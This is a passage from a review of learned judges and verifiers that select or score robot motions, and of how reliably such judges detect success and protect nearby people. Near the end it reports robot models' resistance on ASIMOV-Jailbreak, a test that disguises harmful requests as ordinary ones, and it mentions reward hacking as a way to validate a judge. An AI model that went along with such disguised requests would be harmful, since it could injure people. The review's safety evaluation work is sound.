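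| CoVer | Three unfamiliar simulated tasks with difficult wording | 29.7% | About 61% |
| CoVer | Three other simulated tasks, with a stronger policy | 3.8% | 13.1% |

The real-robot samples are small, with 40 attempts per method for RoboMonkey and 70 for RoVer. RoVer's simulated figure is also the best among several settings for the number of candidates. Even so, all three verifiers improved a policy without retraining it, and they are much faster than a video model. RoboMonkey takes about 0.65 seconds to generate and score 16 candidates.

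A verifier can fail when it is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Kwok and colleagues tested RoboMonkey's verifier with a different policy, π0, and deliberately difficult instructions. The verifier failed to choose good actions, which they attribute to the difference from its training data. An unfamiliar policy alone may not cause this failure, because in *RoboMonkey* the same verifier reduced the action errors of three other policies by 5% to 15% on recordings similar to its training data.

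A verifier that does well on recordings may not do well on a robot. V-GPS, an earlier verifier, reduced OpenVLA's action error by 6% on recorded situations. On the real robot, however, OpenVLA succeeded in 30% of attempts with V-GPS and 35% without it. That difference is only two attempts in 40, but V-GPS also lowered success in simulation.

RoVer had a different mismatch with the policy MoDE, which proposes a chunk of several actions at a time. RoVer scored only the first action in each chunk, and the robot executed the rest unchecked. The average number of tasks completed in a row rose from 4.01 to 4.12 at best, and adding candidates did not always help.

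### Separating sampling from judging

Sampling more candidate motions helps only if the judge can pick out a good one. If a robot draws 16 motions independently from its policy and picks one at random, it behaves just as if it had drawn one. The extra candidates only make it more likely that a good motion is available. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separately checks whether any candidate from the same starting state leads to success and whether the selection rule then picks it.

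The relation is:

success rate with a judge = C × R

C is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one success, and R is the share of those sets from which the judge picks a success. Sudhakar and colleagues' policy succeeded 31% of the time, and an ideal judge choosing the best of several complete attempts would raise this to 48%, so C is 0.48. Random choice would succeed 31% of the time, so its R is 0.31/0.48, or about 0.65. A judge with an R of 0.80 would raise success to 38%, but one with an R of 0.50 would lower it to 24%.

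The 48% also shows that attempts from the same starting position tend to fail together, since just two independent attempts would include a success 1 − 0.69² ≈ 52% of the time. The ideal judge in this calculation chooses among complete attempts, so a system that chooses again every few seconds could in principle do better.

*RoboMonkey* shows how much can depend on the judge. An ideal judge that always picked the candidate closest to the demonstrated action would beat OpenVLA's single action even when choosing from just over 100 random ones. With 10,000 candidates based on OpenVLA's proposals, it would reduce the error by 59%. The actual verifier reduced it by 21% with 64 candidates.

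A sampling method that alters the candidates can change the success rate even when the choice among them is random. Kwok and colleagues therefore tested π0 with one random rewording of the instruction and no verifier. Success went from 41.5% to 42.3% on familiar simulated tasks and from 29.7% to 28.7% on unfamiliar ones, and ranged from 78% on one task to 1% on another. CoVer improved on π0 by 16 percentage points on familiar tasks and 31 on unfamiliar ones, so almost all of the improvement came from choosing well among the candidates.

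They also trained π0 itself on reworded instructions, which raised success on the familiar tasks to only 44%. CoVer improved that policy too, raising its success to 65.5%. The verifier seems to have benefited more from the rewordings than the policy did.

In RoVer, the judge improves the candidates as well as choosing among them. With the same total number of candidates, sampling in the direction the judge suggested worked better than adding random noise for two of the three policies, including Dita. The judge made the final choice with both sampling methods, so the difference came from better candidates.

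Sudhakar and colleagues' Lego results, described earlier, fit this pattern. The critic trained only on successes used the same sampling method and video model but did about as well as no critic. These small samples therefore give no sign that sampling and prediction help much without a judge that can recognise failure.

### What the experiments measured

The motion-selection experiments above measure completion, progress, the position of an object or the distance from a demonstrated action. None measures contact force or how close a robot came to a person. Kwok and colleagues begin with a robot that should put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in an oven, where it could melt or catch fire. Their tests would score this failure the same as missing the container.

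Better completion can reduce the collisions that get in the way of a task, as in Robometer's bowl experiment. OpenVLA often hit a wall while moving an eggplant to a basket, and *RoboMonkey* reports a 19-point higher success rate on that task.

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a verifier on whether each of a policy's own attempts succeeded, which avoids treating every departure from a demonstration as an error. However, like RoboJev's labels, these labels record only completion, so they do not penalise harm done during an attempt.

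The plan-revision experiments came closer to measuring safety and comfort. Guan and colleagues looked at whether the robot pointed scissors at a person or crushed bread, but reported no force measurements. CRISP's participants rated how appropriate and likeable a gesture was. They watched a simulated robot on a screen, so their ratings do not show how they would feel with a real arm moving beside them.

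### When the search should stop

Guan and colleagues designed their loop to end when the critic finds no fault. They recognised that this may never happen with GPT-4V, which criticised nearly all the good videos in their benchmark. For the robot tasks, they report how many rounds it took to remove each fault, but not whether GPT-4V then approved the result.

A critic can also end the search too early. Let g be the chance that a revised motion is good, a the chance that the critic approves a good motion, and b the chance that it approves a bad one. If every round is independent:

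average number of rounds = 1 / [ga + (1 − g)b]

share of approved motions that are bad = (1 − g)b / [ga + (1 − g)b]

The table assumes that 30% of revised motions are good. The first two rows use approval rates from GPT-4V's benchmark, and the third is hypothetical.

| Critic | Good motions approved | Bad motions approved | Average rounds | Approved motions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 6% | 7% | 15 | 73% |
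| GPT-4V with perfect feedback on what happened | 98% | 22% | 2 | 34% |
| A stricter critic | 80% | 2% | 4 | 6% |

With GPT-4V alone, the robot would try about 15 times, and GPT-4V's approval would not help identify good motions, since 70% of all motions are bad anyway. Perfect feedback ends the search quickly, but a third of the approved motions are still bad. The stricter critic rejects one good motion in five and takes two more rounds, but it makes far fewer dangerous mistakes. When a bad motion could hurt someone, the extra rounds are worthwhile if they take place in a simulator, but on a real robot they would mean more bad motions near people.

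Real rounds are not independent. A planner may repeat the same fault, as it did with the spoon, and a critic that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. Because the search ends at the first approval, a single miss can lead to a faulty plan being accepted.

CRISP also finishes only when the critic reviews the whole gesture and finds no fault, so a critic that always found one could keep the loop running. Within that loop, the search for a joint angle scores three values per round, and a highest score of at least 8 ends only that search. As in best-of-N selection, each extra candidate is another chance for the critic to overrate a bad one. The later review of the whole gesture is a second check, but the same model does it and may repeat its mistake. A limit on the number of rounds prevents an endless search, but the last motion may still be unacceptable when the limit is reached.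 The system could then ask a person or abandon the task.

Best-of-N selection always picks one of the candidate motions. If all five would hit someone's hand, Sudhakar and colleagues' critic still picks the one that seems to make the most progress. RoboMonkey and RoVer give each motion a score, but they learned those scores from comparisons, so no particular value means "safe enough". A developer would have to set a threshold using labelled examples of harmful motions. Adding "stay still" to the candidates would not solve this by itself, because a judge trained to reward progress would usually rank it below any motion that appears to advance the task.

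## Reports from judges in routine use

Several groups have run learned judges on real robots for hours, days or weeks, with people stepping in only occasionally. Their reports are good evidence of how much labour a judge saves in one setting, but weaker evidence of how often the judge is wrong, because most measure the combined performance of the robot, the learning method and the judge.

### An unmodified VLM as a filter

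Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, ran five WidowX arms for a few weeks and collected more than 30,000 attempts. Their system, SOAR, used CogVLM, a general VLM, without extra training. CogVLM picked a feasible task from a list, then classified each attempt as a success or failure from its final frame. They trained the next policy only on the attempts CogVLM labeled successful.

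Training on the approved attempts doubled the policy's success rate across ten scenes. That improvement alone does not establish how accurate CogVLM's verdicts were.

The researchers expected a VLM to mislabel some attempts and designed the training to tolerate those errors. SOAR's policy learns to reach a goal image, and many of its goal images come from later frames of the same recording. If a robot told to put a spoon in a bowl drops the spoon beside the bowl, the recording still teaches the policy how to get a spoon to that spot. A separate model, which does not learn from the robot's attempts, turns instructions into goal images. When the researchers instead trained a policy directly on the instructions, it improved much less efficiently.

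### Scoring policies around the clock

AutoEval, which Zhou and colleagues built a year later for the same type of arm, uses a much narrower judge. They fine-tuned a VLM called PaliGemma on about 1,000 images of each scene and used it only once it was more than 95% accurate. If it fell short, they retrained it on images it had misclassified. A second learned policy resets the scene after each attempt.

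In one 24-hour run, a single station made about 850 attempts at opening and closing a drawer and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the run took about three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for the same evaluation by hand. After two months and roughly 200 hours of operation, the success classifiers were still 96% accurate.

They also compared AutoEval with human-run evaluations of six policies on five tasks and found an average correlation of 0.942. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that added five successes to every policy's total would still get a perfect 1. Of the 30 combinations of policy and task, AutoEval counted more successes than people did in 10, fewer in 2 and the same number in 18. The table shows the four largest gaps and the overall totals.

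| Policy and task | Successes, AutoEval | Successes, people |
|---|---|---|
| Open π0, folding a cloth | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Open π0, opening a drawer | 29 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Octo, closing a drawer | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| SuSIE, closing a drawer | 18 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| All 30 combinations | 408 of 1,500 | 379 of 1,500 |

The overall difference is small, but on the cloth task it moved Open π0 from fourth place to second. Octo never closed the drawer, so each of its attempts could have produced a false positive. Some of the gaps may also be due to chance or failed resets.

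Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts at putting a toy eggplant in a sink and found that AutoEval had wrongly passed three of them because of failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous attempt, the final image shows a success whatever the robot did. Checking the first image would catch this. A person reviewing the recordings would also catch it, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that reviewing 50 takes one to two minutes.

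AutoEval's success rate also excludes attempts in which a motor fails. When an arm hits its surroundings hard enough to cause a failure, the system restarts the motor and repeats the attempt. A policy that often strikes the drawer could therefore have the same success rate as a gentle one, although users also receive a count of motor restarts.

Navasardyan and colleagues object that the comparison with people tested the whole pipeline without isolating the classifier. In such a test, the classifier's errors can cancel out. For example, five wrong approvals and five wrong rejections in 50 attempts leave the number of recorded successes unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did test the classifier separately, but on only about 100 images per scene. A score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 89% to 98%, and it does not separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections.

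### Practising against a countdown

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a VLM to predict how many steps a robot still needs to reach its goal. They used the prediction, d, both as a reward and as a success detector:

reward = d(before the action) − d(after the action)

success = 1 if d ≤ s, otherwise 0

The threshold s is a very small number of steps. If an action lowers the estimate from 20 steps to 17, the reward is 3. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate rises to 30, the reward is −13. One copy of the model stays fixed and supplies these rewards while another copy, the policy, learns from them.

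In the main real-world experiment, robots pushed blocks around a table. One person watched three or four robot stations for about 20 hours and stepped in only when a block fell off or a station had gone five minutes without a shuffle. The success rate rose from about 62% to 87%. The robots also practised pushing a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the judge had seen in the robot training data. Their success rate on this task rose from about 63% to 85% in eight hours.

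The method did not work on its own in a simulated task in which a robot pushes a peg into a socket. The cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus when the simulator registered success. A real robot would need another sensor to detect this.

The block-pushing result is strong evidence that the judge was good enough for that task, where a bad push does little damage, but it does not measure the judge's error rate. Liang and colleagues point out that a policy's improvement reflects the judge, the learning algorithm and the control system together. Wan and colleagues list policy improvement as one of three common ways to validate a judge, alongside agreement with human labels and resistance to reward hacking.

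A judge's own verdicts are weaker evidence of improvement. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a robot that made 456 attempts over six hours of practice, while a VLM chose the tasks and judged success. The longest stretch without human help was 48 minutes. The success rate during practice rose to about 70%, but this was an average of the VLM's last 20 verdicts. A policy that had learned behaviour the VLM wrongly judged as success would have produced the same rise. In a separate test of five models on pairs of images, GPT-5.6 Terra judged success correctly every time. That makes the problem less likely with this model, but a fixed test cannot include behaviour that a policy has yet to learn.

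### People label success in RECAP

RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, relies on people to label outcomes and trains on failed attempts as well as successful ones, according to the original paper, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, contradicts the paper on both points, describing RECAP as using a VLM to label each attempt and discarding the failures.

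RECAP does include a learned judge, but its job is to work out which actions helped. Each step costs the robot 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The judge, a value function, learns from the human labels to predict the total still to come. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and after ten steps it predicts 80. The advantage of those ten steps is:

advantage = −10 + (−80) − (−100) = 10

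The robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the action is labeled "positive" in the training data. The policy learns from both kinds of action and is then prompted to produce positive ones.

RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its policies made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These results are impressive for a learned value function, but they do not show that a VLM can replace the people who label success.

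Human labels also let the developers include criteria beyond completion. In the evaluations, raters assessed several aspects of quality, which the researchers combined into one success label. An espresso attempt failed if the robot spilled the coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. In another test, a folded T-shirt counted only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of training, the policy succeeded at this 97% of the time. Stricter labels might discourage rough contact in the same way if raters could see it, but Amin and colleagues did not test this.

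### What Google DeepMind reports

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, decides when a robot has finished one step and can start the next. Hansen and Xu report that it detects success more accurately than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and now works from video so that it can catch spills and slips during an attempt. Their announcement shows the success-detection scores in a chart and discusses two related abilities in more detail:

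- *Progress.* The model sorted video frames into five equal bands of completion with 57.4% accuracy. Guessing would give 20% if the bands were equally common.
- *Timing.* It found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than other leading models on a physical safety test of detecting nearby people. They also say it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear, but they do not say how often it failed to stop. Google DeepMind's model card (2026) lists success detection as one of the model's specialities. For known limitations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

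In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87%. The figure also combines the ER model's errors in judging with errors in movement, so it does not measure how often the ER model marked an unfinished step as complete.

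凤凰网 also reports results from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test that disguises harmful requests to a robot as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them and ER 2 resisted 82%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from noticing that carrying out a harmless one is about to injure someone.

### People near the robots

The risk to people in these systems depends partly on what they do while the robot is running. The table compares their roles and the main protections.

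| System | What people did | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Left the arms running, sometimes overnight | Barriers to keep objects on the table |
| AutoEval | Came when the system sent an alert, to move objects or a fallen arm | Limits on the arm's reach and effort, to protect the robot and scene |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues' block pushing | Watched several stations and replaced fallen blocks | An operator who could end an attempt |
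| RECAP | Reset scenes, watched some attempts and corrected mistakes by remote control | An operator who could take over |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 demonstration | Came near a humanoid robot | The model stopped the robot |

Only the Gemini demonstration specifically tested protection for people. People also come within reach of a robot arm during resets, but none of the results above includes contact force or the distance between robot and person. RECAP's success criteria cover only the coffee, the clothes and the boxes, so an attempt in which the robot lightly hit someone's arm could still count as a success.

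### Why the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence

None of these papers and announcements describes an injury that a wrong completion verdict contributed to. This is reassuring only if people were often within reach of the robots and someone would have published a report of any injury.

Suppose a robot makes n independent attempts beside a person and never injures anyone. If the chance of injury per attempt is p, the chance of seeing no injuries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the risk:

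p ≈ 3/n

For 30,000 attempts, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. SOAR made that many attempts, but the attempts cannot support such a limit because SOAR was designed to run without human supervision, so most of them gave the robots little or no opportunity to hurt anyone.

Some records are also unpublished. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the warehouse recordings behind ARMOR, another study of robot failures, are not public. Even a published accident report might not mention the judge. If a false "done" verdict sends an arm to its next task while a worker is still reaching into its path, the report may record only that the arm struck the worker. To trace the injury to the verdict, investigators would need the judge's output, the images it received and the robot's commands from the same few seconds.
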